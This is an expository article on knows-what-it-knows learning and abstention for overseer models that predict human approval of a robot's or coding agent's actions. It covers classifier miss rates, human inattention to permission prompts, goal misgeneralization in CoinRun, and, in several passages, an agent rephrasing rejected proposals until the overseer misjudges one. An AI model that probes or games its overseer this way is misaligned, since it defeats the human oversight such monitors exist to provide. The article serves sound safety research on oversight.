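# Knows-what-it-knows learning and novelty detection for models that predict human approval

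## Why should a model of an overseer be able to say "I don't know"?

An overseer model learns to predict how a human overseer would judge an action. Developers build these models because AI agents can propose far more actions than a person has time to check. The model trains on verdicts the person has already given, then supplies verdicts on further actions. Reward models are a widely used kind. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of outputs, asks which they prefer, and trains the model on their choices. The developer then uses the model's scores to rate or train another AI system.

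A robot makes coffee in an office. Before each movement it sends a proposal, such as "lift the kettle" or "push the mug to the left". For the first few weeks the office manager approves or rejects every proposal herself. An overseer model learns from her verdicts and then takes over. Besides "approve" and "reject", the model can abstain (written ⊥), which means it gives no prediction. An abstention usually leads to a query, a request for the manager's own answer, and the robot waits until she replies. This arrangement saves her time only if abstentions are rare, and it is safe only if the model abstains when its prediction would have been badly wrong.

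A similar model is already in use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that decides in place of a human whether to approve a coding agent's commands. It works from written rules and the user's messages rather than from one person's past verdicts, as the office model does. It can only allow or block a command and has no ⊥. The system hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

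### A vase on the counter

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by the Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut, uses the coffee robot to show a limit on what training data can settle. Throughout training, the counter held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on it, and the quickest way to the mug would knock the vase over. The training data don't show whether the manager would approve.

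The manager's past verdicts fit several rules. One rule rejects any movement that breaks something, another depends only on how soon the coffee is ready, and a third favours breaking vases. No vase appeared in any of the cases she judged, so all three rules match every verdict and have zero training error. A larger network, or more training on the same verdicts, cannot provide evidence for one rule over another. Training will still settle on one, but the choice will depend on the learning procedure (which may favour simple rules, for instance), not on the manager's opinion of vases.

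What happened on the counter is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it received in training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes this shift as often inevitable, because real settings contain people, materials and wear that a controlled training setting lacks. A single input unlike those the training process would produce is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

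Adding vases to the training data solves the problem only for vases. Plaut argues that nobody can cover every situation in advance, and that new ones keep arising after training. Constant human supervision would catch the mistake, but it would use up the time that the overseer model was supposed to save, and people may answer too slowly to check each action before it happens. Plaut also considers having a second AI system supervise, which is what an overseer model does, but he objects that the problem returns if the supervisor generalises wrongly. The remaining option is for the system to recognise unfamiliar cases and ask.

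In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped gaps and avoided enemies competently, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. Going to the wall had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level.

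An overseer model need not start from nothing, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing already has plenty of evidence about what people think of broken vases. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) made a similar point before such models were common, arguing that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the data it needs, and that the difficulty is getting it to use the data in the right way. This background knowledge leaves fewer cases undetermined, but some remain, because much of what an overseer model has to predict is specific to one person and one task. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, a forced overwrite or a deletion, but misjudged whether the user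 had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a batch of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for something the user had never mentioned.

### Missing data and noisy answers

The vase leaves the model uncertain because data are missing. Other uncertainty comes from the overseer. Suppose the manager approves a second cup of coffee half the time, depending on her mood, and nothing the model can observe reveals her mood. After n verdicts, the model can estimate her approval rate with a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is 0.05 after a hundred verdicts and 0.005 after ten thousand, but it still can't predict her next verdict better than chance. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric if it would remain, as with the manager's next verdict.

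The same probability can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The model may output 0.5 for the second cup because it has seen the manager split evenly, and 0.5 for the vase because it has seen nothing relevant. Asking her about the vase is very useful because her answer eliminates at least one of the competing rules, while asking about the second cup teaches the model almost nothing. The manager may still want to make the decision about the cup herself. Plaut argues for handing risky decisions to a supervisor even when the uncertainty is irreducible, though the purpose is then to let a person choose the risk rather than to improve the model.

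Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, does not separate the two cases either. If a model is calibrated, the manager would approve about 90% of the proposals to which it gives a 90% chance of approval. Calibration is measured over many proposals, and one vase among ten thousand routine movements hardly changes the frequencies, so a model can be well calibrated over a month and confidently wrong about the vase.

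### Three questions that look like one

"Can this prediction be trusted?" runs together three questions, and a detector built for one of them need not answer the others.

- Is the input unlike the training data?
- Is the model unsure of the human's answer?
- Would the human's answer be right?

A model can be confident about an unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Shown an airplane, it may answer "dog" with high confidence if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. This can happen because the classifier learned how the two animals differ but never had to learn what makes something an animal. Similarly, the overseer model in the office may be 99% sure that the manager would approve the movement that breaks the vase, because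 the manager has always approved reaching for the mug.

An object can also be unfamiliar without warranting a query. If every earlier mug was white, a red mug is unfamiliar but harmless, and asking about it wastes the manager's time. The second cup, by contrast, is entirely familiar, but the model is right to be unsure about it.

In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compared detectors that use a network's confidence with detectors that use its internal features. The feature-based detectors were better at spotting out-of-distribution images but worse at spotting the network's mistakes. An engineer who picks a detector by its score on unfamiliar images may therefore pick the one that is worse at catching errors. This matters for an overseer model because its errors cause the damage.

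A model can correctly predict that a human would approve of an action even when the human would be wrong to approve. Suppose the kettle has a frayed cable on the side that the manager cannot see. The proposal "switch on the kettle" is familiar, and the model correctly predicts with high confidence that she would approve, so a detector of novelty or uncertainty would not flag it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) starts from this gap between what a system did and what its evaluator believes it did, and proposes modeling the evaluator's beliefs to interpret the feedback correctly.

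Inattention has the same effect as a hidden cable. Anthropic ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session, during which the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company published these figures in support of its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so the true rate for developers on their own projects may well be higher. These caveats don't explain the decline within a session as easily. An overseer model that perfectly predicted the late-session verdicts would approve about 95% of the dangerous commands. So whoever builds an overseer model has to decide whether it should predict the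 manager's judgement when fresh and with time to think, or after fifty prompts. There are also some actions that no human could judge correctly in either state.

### Where the problem entered AI safety

Soares and Benja Fallenstein named the problem "inductive ambiguity identification" in a 2014 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Induction means drawing a general rule from examples. A later revision, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, raises the question of how a system could find dimensions that its training data don't cover, and suggests generating queries that resemble earlier examples but differ along such a dimension. For the robot, that would mean showing the manager the usual counter with a vase added.

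The standard illustration is an old story about an army that trains a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs. The network does remarkably well, but then somebody notices that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, and that the network has learned to measure brightness. The details vary (Soares has the tanks photographed under cloud, while Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, has them in sunshine), so it is safer to treat the story as a parable than as history. A good learner would notice that "tank" and "bright picture" both fit the examples, and ask which one the user meant.

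In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues put the problem first among eight research topics. They compared it to "robustness to distributional change", the name Dario Amodei and colleagues had given to a very similar problem that year. Amodei and colleagues asked how a system can behave well when the inputs in use differ from those in training, either through assumptions that make correct generalisation possible or by detecting the novelty and doing something conservative, such as querying a human. The two groups drew the boundaries a little differently, but Taylor and colleagues considered the underlying technical challenge to be the same. *Learning Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, still lists shifted inputs and failed human oversight among the reasons why a model that did well in training may act unsafely elsewhere.

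### Why average accuracy is too weak

Most guarantees in machine learning concern averages. A standard one, the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, the learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. If the robot makes 1,000 proposals a day and ε is 0.001, the manager should expect up to one wrong verdict a day. The guarantee doesn't identify which verdict is wrong, or make errors less likely where they would do the most harm. It also no longer holds when the source of inputs changes, so it didn't cover the vase.

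High average accuracy can mean little in a model that predicts approval. In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, so a model that always output "approve" would match them 97% of the time without stopping any action.

Online learning, another branch of the theory, does not assume that inputs keep coming from the same source, and it bounds the total number of mistakes over a sequence of inputs. But the learner finds out about each mistake only after making it, and if the bound is twenty, any of those twenty mistakes could be the one about the vase. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* rejects both kinds of bound for settings where one mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe, and asks instead for predictors that are either reliable or indicate when they might not be. Taylor and colleagues object for the same reason to methods that output a set of possible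 answers with, say, a 95% chance of containing the true one. They want guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and admit that this may look extreme for typical uses of machine learning.

Requiring a model to say "I don't know" rather than ever make a wrong prediction is extreme for many uses. If the robot spills coffee, someone can wipe the counter, and it is sensible to compare the overseer model with whatever would have happened without it. Anthropic judges its own system, which has a 17% miss rate, in this way. It considers the system a large improvement for users who had switched off all checks, arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each command with care, and no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The stricter requirement is appropriate when errors can't be undone. It matters even more when the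 agent reacts to the overseer model, because a robot that rephrases a rejected proposal until one version passes will eventually find proposals that the model misjudges, however rare they are among ordinary ones.

A model that abstains (outputs ⊥) on every proposal makes no errors, but the manager again has to approve each movement of the kettle. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit abstentions as well as errors. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, the precedent that Taylor and colleagues cite, limits both. The order of the questions also matters. Soares imagines a system that is learning what people value. It asks the operators about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and it doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest.

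## What does KWIK learning guarantee, and how do its algorithms work?

A KWIK learner may abstain, but every prediction it gives must be accurate, and the number of abstentions must stay under a known limit. Strehl and Littman coined the term in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for algorithms that can determine whether their own estimates are accurate enough to use. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) then turned the idea into a general framework in *Knows What It Knows*.

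### The protocol

The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, the set of rules among which it looks for the true one, and two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest error that still counts as accurate. The second, δ, is the largest acceptable probability that the whole run fails. Li and colleagues treat everything outside the learner as an opponent, which they call the environment. A run goes as follows:

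1. The environment picks the true rule h* from H and keeps it hidden. It may pick whichever rule is hardest for the learner.
2. The environment picks an input x, again in the least helpful way it can, and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner either predicts an output ŷ or abstains (⊥).
4. If the learner predicts, ŷ must lie within ε of the correct output y = h*(x). One prediction outside that margin makes the entire run a failure. The learner does not see y.
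5. If the learner abstains, it sees y, or a noisy observation of y, and can learn from it.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat indefinitely.

An algorithm meets the KWIK standard if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of abstentions never exceeds a bound B(ε, δ). Ideally, B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H, such as the number of features.

In the office example, x is the robot's proposal, h* is the manager's rule for approving proposals, and each ⊥ leads to a query. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the proposals, so it also holds when unusual proposals come from bad luck, a rearranged kitchen or a new model of robot, as they would in an office where nobody is trying to trick the overseer model.

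The δ applies to the whole run, so it is much stricter than a per-prediction error rate. A method that is right 95% of the time on each prediction will make about 50 errors in 1,000 predictions. A KWIK learner with δ = 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of making no inaccurate predictions, however long the run. The bound B limits how many abstentions there are, but not when they happen. If B is 40, the manager might answer 39 queries in the first month and the last one ten years later. The accuracy guarantee assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that h* is in H. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call this a major limitation.

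### PAC learning and mistake bounds

KWIK combines parts of two older frameworks, PAC learning and mistake-bound learning (the branch of online learning that limits the total number of errors).

| Framework | Where inputs come from | When the learner sees the correct answer | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | One fixed distribution | During an initial training period | The error rate after training |
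| Mistake-bound | An opponent | After a mistake | The total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | An opponent | After an abstention | The total number of abstentions, with every prediction accurate |

The third column is important for an overseer model because a mistake-bound learner needs feedback when it is wrong. If the overseer model wrongly approves a movement while the manager is in a meeting, she may never find out, and the model will then get no correction. A KWIK learner doesn't need this feedback, because it learns only from the answers it requests.

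Any KWIK algorithm can become a mistake-bound algorithm with the same bound, B, by guessing wherever it would have abstained. It would have abstained at most B times, so it makes at most B mistakes (Balsubramani, 2015, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*).

A mistake-bound learner can't, in general, be converted into a KWIK learner. Suppose there are a million candidate rules for the manager's verdicts. A mistake-bound learner can predict the verdict that most of the remaining rules give. Each time it is wrong, at least half of those rules are eliminated, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. A KWIK learner has to abstain whenever even one remaining rule disagrees with the others, because that rule may be the true one. For some simple classes of rules, this makes the number of abstentions exponentially larger than the number of mistakes.

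*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) penalizes each error and each abstention. If the learner saw the correct answer in every round, KWIK would be the special case where the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention. Saving the manager's time would then never justify risking an error.

KWIK also treats abstaining as temporary. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points this out and studies learners that, like KWIK learners, get feedback only when they abstain, but can keep abstaining indefinitely. The difference would matter to a manager who always wants to decide about second cups of coffee herself. A KWIK learner gets no credit for leaving those decisions to her, and it has to predict once its queries run out.

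### Where the idea came from

KWIK grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. The agent has to decide when to use what it has already learned and when to explore. The algorithm in *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts with a model in which every action in every situation brings the maximum reward. The agent follows the best plan under this model and corrects the model as observations come in. This leads it to try untested actions, and it either finds a high reward or learns that there is none.

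R-MAX separates the quantities it has already estimated accurately from those that need more data. Li and colleagues asked which properties of a learner make this kind of exploration efficient, and arrived at the two KWIK requirements. The first is that estimates labelled "known" must be accurate, so that the agent can plan with them. The second is a limit on the number of "unknown" labels, which bounds the time the agent can waste exploring. Strehl and Littman proved a result of this type for environments whose next state is a linear function of known features plus noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, their agent behaves near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

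An overseer model has to respond to the unknown quite differently from R-MAX. An R-MAX robot that had never moved its arm past a vase would assume that doing so earned the maximum reward, and try it. The KWIK protocol only requires that the learner sees an answer after abstaining, so the learner can equally well ask the manager before the robot risks breaking the vase.

KWIK's origin in exploration also explains why it makes no assumption about how inputs arise. Earlier work on the same kind of regression had assumed that the inputs were fixed in advance. Strehl and Littman could not assume this, because an exploring agent's next input depends on what it has learned. For example, an agent that finds one route slow takes another, and so meets different inputs.

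Likewise, when the overseer model in the office rejects reaching across the counter, the robot starts to propose going around it, and these new proposals may look nothing like the old ones. A PAC guarantee then no longer holds, because the overseer model's own verdicts have changed the source of the inputs. A KWIK guarantee allows each input to depend in any way on everything that came before, so it covers even a robot that rephrases a rejected proposal until some version passes. If the true rule is in H and the run is not in the fraction δ where the guarantee can fail, rephrasing can trigger more queries, up to B, but can never produce a wrong approval.

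### What two observations settle

Li and colleagues introduce KWIK with an agent that has to travel through a small network by whichever of three paths has the lowest total cost. Three numbers describe each link. The link's cost is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the agent doesn't know the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. On its first trip it takes the middle path and sees that links described by [1,1,1] cost 3 and links described by [1,0,0] cost 1.

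A standard regression algorithm could choose weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit these observations perfectly. With those weights, the middle path costs 13 and the other two cost 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle path. But the true weights are 1, 2 and 0, which give the top path a cost of only 12. The agent never discovers this because the middle path yields no data that could contradict its estimate.

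A KWIK learner considers every set of weights that fits the observations. The link [1,0,0] shows that w₁ = 1, and the link [1,1,1] then shows that w₂ + w₃ = 2. The cost of a link described by [0,1,1] must therefore be 2, whatever the separate values of w₂ and w₃:

w·[0,1,1] = w·[1,1,1] − w·[1,0,0] = 3 − 1 = 2

The cost of [0,0,1] is w₃. The observations are consistent with any value of w₃, as long as w₂ makes up the difference, so the learner abstains. The agent then tries the top path, sees that [0,0,1] costs 0, and can work out all three weights.

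In the office example, the three numbers rate a movement's delay, noise and damage, and the manager gives each movement an annoyance score. After two scores, the model can determine how annoying noise and damage are together, but not how much of that is due to the damage, because neither has occurred without the other in its data.

The learner's general rule is to predict when the new input is a linear combination of inputs whose answers it has seen, and to abstain otherwise. Each abstention adds an input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so with d features the learner abstains at most d times, which is 3 in the example.

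Both [0,1,1] and [0,0,1] were new to the learner, but it had to abstain only on [0,0,1]. An input can even be far from all the data and still be safe to predict. The input [5,0,0] is at a distance of 4 from the nearest observed input, while [0,0,1] is at a distance of about 1.4. A detector that flagged inputs by distance would flag [5,0,0] first, even though the learner can work out that its cost is 5. That prediction is safe only if costs are linear. If the cost actually rose with the square of the first number, the learner would still answer 5, but the true cost would be 25.

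### Memorization and enumeration

The simplest KWIK algorithm, memorization, stores every answer it receives. It abstains the first time it receives an input and repeats the stored answer afterwards, so it abstains at most |X| times, where X is the set of possible inputs. Memorization works for any rule if the answers contain no noise, but it never generalizes. If each of thirty objects may or may not be on the counter, there are more than a billion possible combinations, and the manager would have to judge each one.

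Enumeration does better by using the hypothesis class. The learner keeps a version space V, the set of hypotheses that agree with every answer seen so far. At the start, V contains all of H. If every hypothesis in V predicts the same output for a new input, the learner gives that output. If any two disagree, the learner abstains, gets the correct answer, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

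In the vase example, suppose that H contains only the three rules that fitted all the manager's verdicts before the vase appeared. The rules agree on every routine movement, so the model decides those without asking, but they disagree about the movement that would knock the vase over, so the model abstains and asks the manager. The manager says no, which eliminates every rule except the one against breaking things.

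The bound for enumeration is |H| − 1, and the proof takes two steps.

First, every prediction is correct. The answers come from h*, so they never contradict it, and h* stays in V. The learner predicts only when all hypotheses in V agree, so its prediction matches that of h*.

Second, the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It abstains only when two hypotheses in V disagree. They can't both match the answer, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis from V. V starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps h*, so it can lose at most |H| − 1.

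Li and colleagues apply both algorithms to a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. The learner sees who is in the bar and has to predict whether there will be a fight. With 20 patrons there are 1,048,576 possible groups, and in the worst case memorization has to see the outcome for each. There are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times.

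That is a big improvement, but only because there are few hypotheses. With a billion hypotheses, the bound would again be almost a billion. With luck, the actual number could be lower, because a single answer can eliminate half of the version space or more. But the learner doesn't choose its inputs, and an unhelpful sequence of proposals might eliminate only one hypothesis at a time. Balsubramani also notes that an explicit list of the version space can take an exponential amount of memory.

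The linear learner avoids both problems. It has infinitely many hypotheses, one for every possible set of weights, but it abstains at most d times and never lists the hypotheses. Its stored observations implicitly represent the version space.

Li and colleagues give another infinite class with a small bound. Each input is a point on a plane, and the learner has to predict its distance from an unknown location. The first answer places that location on a circle around the first point. The second answer gives another circle, which leaves at most two candidates, and the answer for a third point off the line through the first two determines which is right. So three abstentions are enough. After only two, the learner can already predict the correct distance for any point on the line through the first two inputs without knowing which candidate is right, because both are equally far from that point.

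### The cost of noisy answers

All of these algorithms assume that each answer is exactly right. But a person's verdicts vary, so a single answer isn't enough to determine the right prediction. The simplest noisy case is a coin with an unknown probability p of landing heads. The learner has to estimate p to within ε from individual tosses. It abstains on the first T tosses, computes the fraction of heads, and outputs that fraction from then on.

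A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of tosses. The probability that the observed fraction differs from p by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives the bound:

T = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 185 queries. Cutting δ to 0.0001 raises the number to 496, while cutting ε to 0.01 instead raises it to 18,445. Greatly reducing the risk of failure therefore takes far fewer extra queries than making the estimate more precise.

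The manager who approves a second cup of coffee half the time can be modeled as a coin of this kind. After 185 queries about second cups, the model may stop querying her and output an estimate such as 0.48. This prediction is accurate in the KWIK sense because the model only has to estimate the probability of approval, not predict her next verdict. The guarantee doesn't determine whether the robot should pour at that probability. The calculation assumes that her answers are independent and that p stays the same, so it would no longer hold if she began to approve second cups less often.

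Noise makes the linear problem much harder. Strehl and Littman's algorithm fits the weights by least squares, which minimises the total squared error, and makes two checks before using the result. The first writes the new input as a combination of earlier inputs and measures the size of the coefficients. Large coefficients mean that the prediction would depend heavily on a few noisy answers. If the same input has come up 100 times before, each coefficient can be 1/100, and averaging reduces the noise to a tenth of that in a single answer. The second check measures how much of the new input lies in directions that the earlier inputs hardly covered. The learner abstains if either measure exceeds its threshold.

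Their bound on abstentions is Õ(d³/ε⁴), where Õ means that constants and logarithmic factors are left out. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by about eight, and halving ε multiplies it by about sixteen. With ten features and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is ten million, while the noise-free problem needs at most ten abstentions. The bound is a proven upper limit, and the algorithm may abstain far less in practice. Some of the increase seems to come from letting inputs depend on the learner's past. Balsubramani reports a bound of Õ(d/ε²) for a weaker opponent who has to fix the inputs without reacting to the learner, and d/ε² is only a thousand for the same ten features and ε.

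*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) gives a simpler algorithm for the same problem. It adds a few made-up observations that pull the estimated weights towards an arbitrary value, then measures how much this pull could change the prediction for the new input. The pull has almost no effect when the real data already determine the prediction closely, so the learner abstains when the effect could be large.

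Walsh and colleagues claim a bound that grows with d instead of d³. But their proof relies on the learner updating its estimate after informative inputs even when it made a prediction. In the KWIK protocol, the learner doesn't see the answer when it predicts. In the office, the manager would have to keep giving verdicts on proposals the model had already decided, which is the work it was supposed to save her. So the improvement doesn't clearly carry over to an overseer model.

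They also tested the method on a simulated stock-trading task, with 20 runs of 250 steps for each algorithm. Agents that used their method to direct exploration learned good behaviour sooner than agents that used ordinary regression or the earlier KWIK algorithm. One version used an abstention threshold of 1.0. Their theorem guarantees nothing useful at that threshold, because the permitted error would be at least twice the length of the true weight vector. The experiment is evidence that the uncertainty measure helps exploration, but it doesn't test whether predictions are as accurate as the theorem guarantees.

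### Combining learners

Li and colleagues also show how to build larger KWIK learners from smaller ones. If the inputs fall into separate kinds, each kind can have its own learner, and the combined learner's bound is the sum of their bounds. Each learner has to meet a smaller δ so that the total chance of failure stays the same. R-MAX and similar algorithms work this way, with one coin learner for each combination of situation, action and next situation.

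The total number of queries can be large. Suppose the robot makes 100 kinds of proposal and the manager approves each kind with its own unknown probability. With ε = 0.1 and an overall δ of 0.05, each coin learner needs 415 answers, so the manager may have to answer 41,500 queries. At 1,000 proposals a day, she would have to check every proposal for about six weeks.

The union algorithm is for a developer who has several hypothesis classes and doesn't know which one contains the true rule. It runs a KWIK learner for each class and passes every input to all of them. If any learner abstains, or if two give different predictions, the union algorithm abstains and receives the correct answer. It then discards every learner whose prediction was wrong and passes the answer to those that abstained.

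In their example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance from x to some unknown point on the number line. The other assumes that the output is a linear function of x. Both abstain on the first two inputs, x = 2 and x = 8, and then observe the outputs 2 and 4. The first learner now infers that the unknown point is 4, so it predicts 3 for x = 1. The second fits a line through the two observations and predicts 5/3. Because they disagree, the union algorithm abstains. The correct output is 3, so the algorithm removes the second learner.

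With k learners, the bound is the sum of their separate bounds plus k − 1. Each abstention happens either because some learner abstained or because two disagreed. A disagreement always eliminates at least one learner, and the learner for the true class is never wrong, so there can be at most k − 1 disagreements. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts k − 1, but its own argument gives the sum.)

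When answers are noisy, the algorithm can't discard a learner after one failure, because the answer may have been a fluke. The version for noisy answers adds up each learner's squared errors on the inputs where the learners clearly disagree, and drops the one with the larger total once there is enough evidence. For two learners with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this can take 3,276 queries, compared with one when there is no noise.

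## Why does the guarantee fail for rich models of human judgement?

KWIK algorithms need a hypothesis class that contains the true rule and is either small or conveniently structured, for example linear. Both conditions are hard to meet for human judgement. A class rich enough to describe it can require more queries than anyone could answer, and even a very rich class may leave out the rule the person follows.

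### Rules with many conditions

Suppose the coffee machine has 20 switches, and the manager approves exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible settings. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses rules of this kind to show how much worse KWIK can do than mistake-bound learning. A mistake-bound learner predicts "reject" until it is wrong, and that one mistake reveals the right setting. A KWIK learner can't predict "reject" for a setting it hasn't seen, because that might be the one she approves. If the opponent saves the approved setting for last, the learner abstains 1,048,575 times.

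Few people have rules like that, but many have rules that require several conditions at once, called conjunctions. The manager might approve a movement only if the mug is upright and nobody is reaching for the kettle. The model can observe n conditions but doesn't know which ones she requires. According to Li and colleagues, a mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes on conjunctions, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain Ω(2^(n/2)) times, a number that grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2).

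The mistake-bound learner starts by assuming that she requires everything, and predicts "reject" if a proposal fails any condition on its list. Whenever this turns out to be wrong, it crosses off every condition that the proposal failed. Each mistake shortens the list, so 40 conditions lead to at most 41 mistakes. (The extra one comes from rules that may also require a condition to be false.)

The opponent can make a KWIK learner do so much worse by arranging the 40 conditions in 20 pairs and proposing only movements that meet exactly one condition in each pair. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such movements. For each one, H contains a rule that requires exactly the 20 conditions it meets. That rule approves this movement and rejects all the others, because each of the others fails at least one of the 20.

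Suppose the manager has rejected every movement so far. When a new movement arrives, its own rule still fits all her answers and predicts "approve". The rule that requires all 40 conditions also fits but predicts "reject", so the learner has to abstain. The manager rejects this movement too, which shows only that she requires at least one of the 20 conditions the movement failed. The opponent can repeat this 1,048,576 times, which takes nearly three years at 1,000 proposals a day.

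An approval would have taught the learner much more, since it would have ruled out 20 conditions at once. The mistake-bound learner gets its approvals by wrongly predicting "reject". All its mistakes are of this kind, because its list always includes every condition she requires. In the office, a wrongful rejection delays the coffee and a wrongful approval breaks the vase, but KWIK treats the two mistakes as equally serious.

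### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues relax KWIK by letting the learner make up to k mistakes. With a million hypotheses and k = 1, the learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict each answer for a given input. It abstains if the smaller group has at least 1,000 members, and otherwise predicts the larger group's answer.

Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so there can be at most 1,000 abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake means that the smaller group was right, which leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. The learner then switches to enumeration and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times. The total is at most about 2,000. In general, the bound is

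(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, tightened this result. For any class of a given size, they bound the number of abstentions and mistakes together by the largest t for which C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,k+1) ≤ |H|, where C(t,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. For a million hypotheses, the two formulas give:

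| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, by the bound of Sayedi and colleagues | Abstentions plus mistakes, by the bound of Zhang and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 (enumeration) | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |

No deterministic learner can do better than the last column on rules with a cut-off, such as a highest level to which the robot may fill a mug. If the learner isn't allowed any mistakes, an opponent can raise the level one step at a time, and each "yes" eliminates only one possible cut-off. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, a person has to try every floor from the bottom up. A second egg lets them skip floors, because they can use it to check the skipped ones after the first breaks.

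Allowing one mistake therefore cuts the number of queries in the worst case by more than 99.8%. But the learner makes that mistake when a small minority of hypotheses is right. With k = 1, it will approve a movement even if as many as 999 of the million hypotheses predict that the manager would reject it. If only a few hypotheses predict that the manager would reject breaking a vase, the learner's one mistake could easily be to approve a movement that breaks one.

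The relaxed learner also needs feedback on its errors, so Sayedi and colleagues assume that it receives the correct answer after every prediction, not only after abstaining. Their general algorithm has to count hypotheses, so its running time grows with |H|.

They give a fast algorithm for conjunctions. They describe it for disjunctions, but it applies here because "reject if any required condition fails" is a disjunction. The learner sorts conditions into required, irrelevant and undecided, and all start as undecided. It rejects any proposal that fails a required condition. Otherwise, its response depends on how many undecided conditions the proposal fails. If there are none, it approves. If there is one, it abstains, and the manager's answer settles that condition. If there are two or more, it predicts "reject". If that prediction is wrong, all the undecided conditions that the proposal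 failed must be irrelevant, so each mistake settles at least two conditions. With n conditions and M mistakes, the learner therefore abstains at most n − 2M times, and M is at most n/2.

For 40 conditions, abstentions and mistakes together never exceed 40, compared with more than a million abstentions under KWIK. Every mistake is a wrongful rejection. This would suit an overseer model very well if the manager also looked at the movements it rejected, but there is no limit on how many correct rejections she would have to read to find the wrong ones. If she doesn't read them, the model remains safe but may keep rejecting harmless movements.

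### Which classes are KWIK-learnable?

In 2008, Li and colleagues left open whether some measure of a hypothesis class determines how many abstentions are needed to learn it. Mistake-bound learning already had such a measure, the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when the true rule is in the class. The opponent shows an input on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, waits for the prediction, and then gives the opposite answer. The learner might predict either answer, so to keep going, the opponent needs plenty of disagreement to remain whichever answer it gives.

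Against a KWIK learner, which abstains on all such inputs, the opponent can give whichever answer prolongs the run. Zhang and Chaudhuri express this as a recursion. Let V be the version space, and let V(x,y) be what remains of it after the answer y to input x. Both quantities below are zero when a single hypothesis remains, and x ranges over the inputs on which V disagrees:

- Mistakes: L(V) = 1 + max over x of min over y of L(V(x,y))
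- KWIK abstentions: K(V) = 1 + max over x of max over y of K(V(x,y))

The second line differs from the first only in having "max" instead of "min". For four possible fill levels, L is 2, because each mistake can eliminate half of them, and K is 3. The extended Littlestone dimension gives the corresponding number for any permitted number of mistakes k. It equals K when k is zero and falls to L when k reaches the Littlestone dimension.

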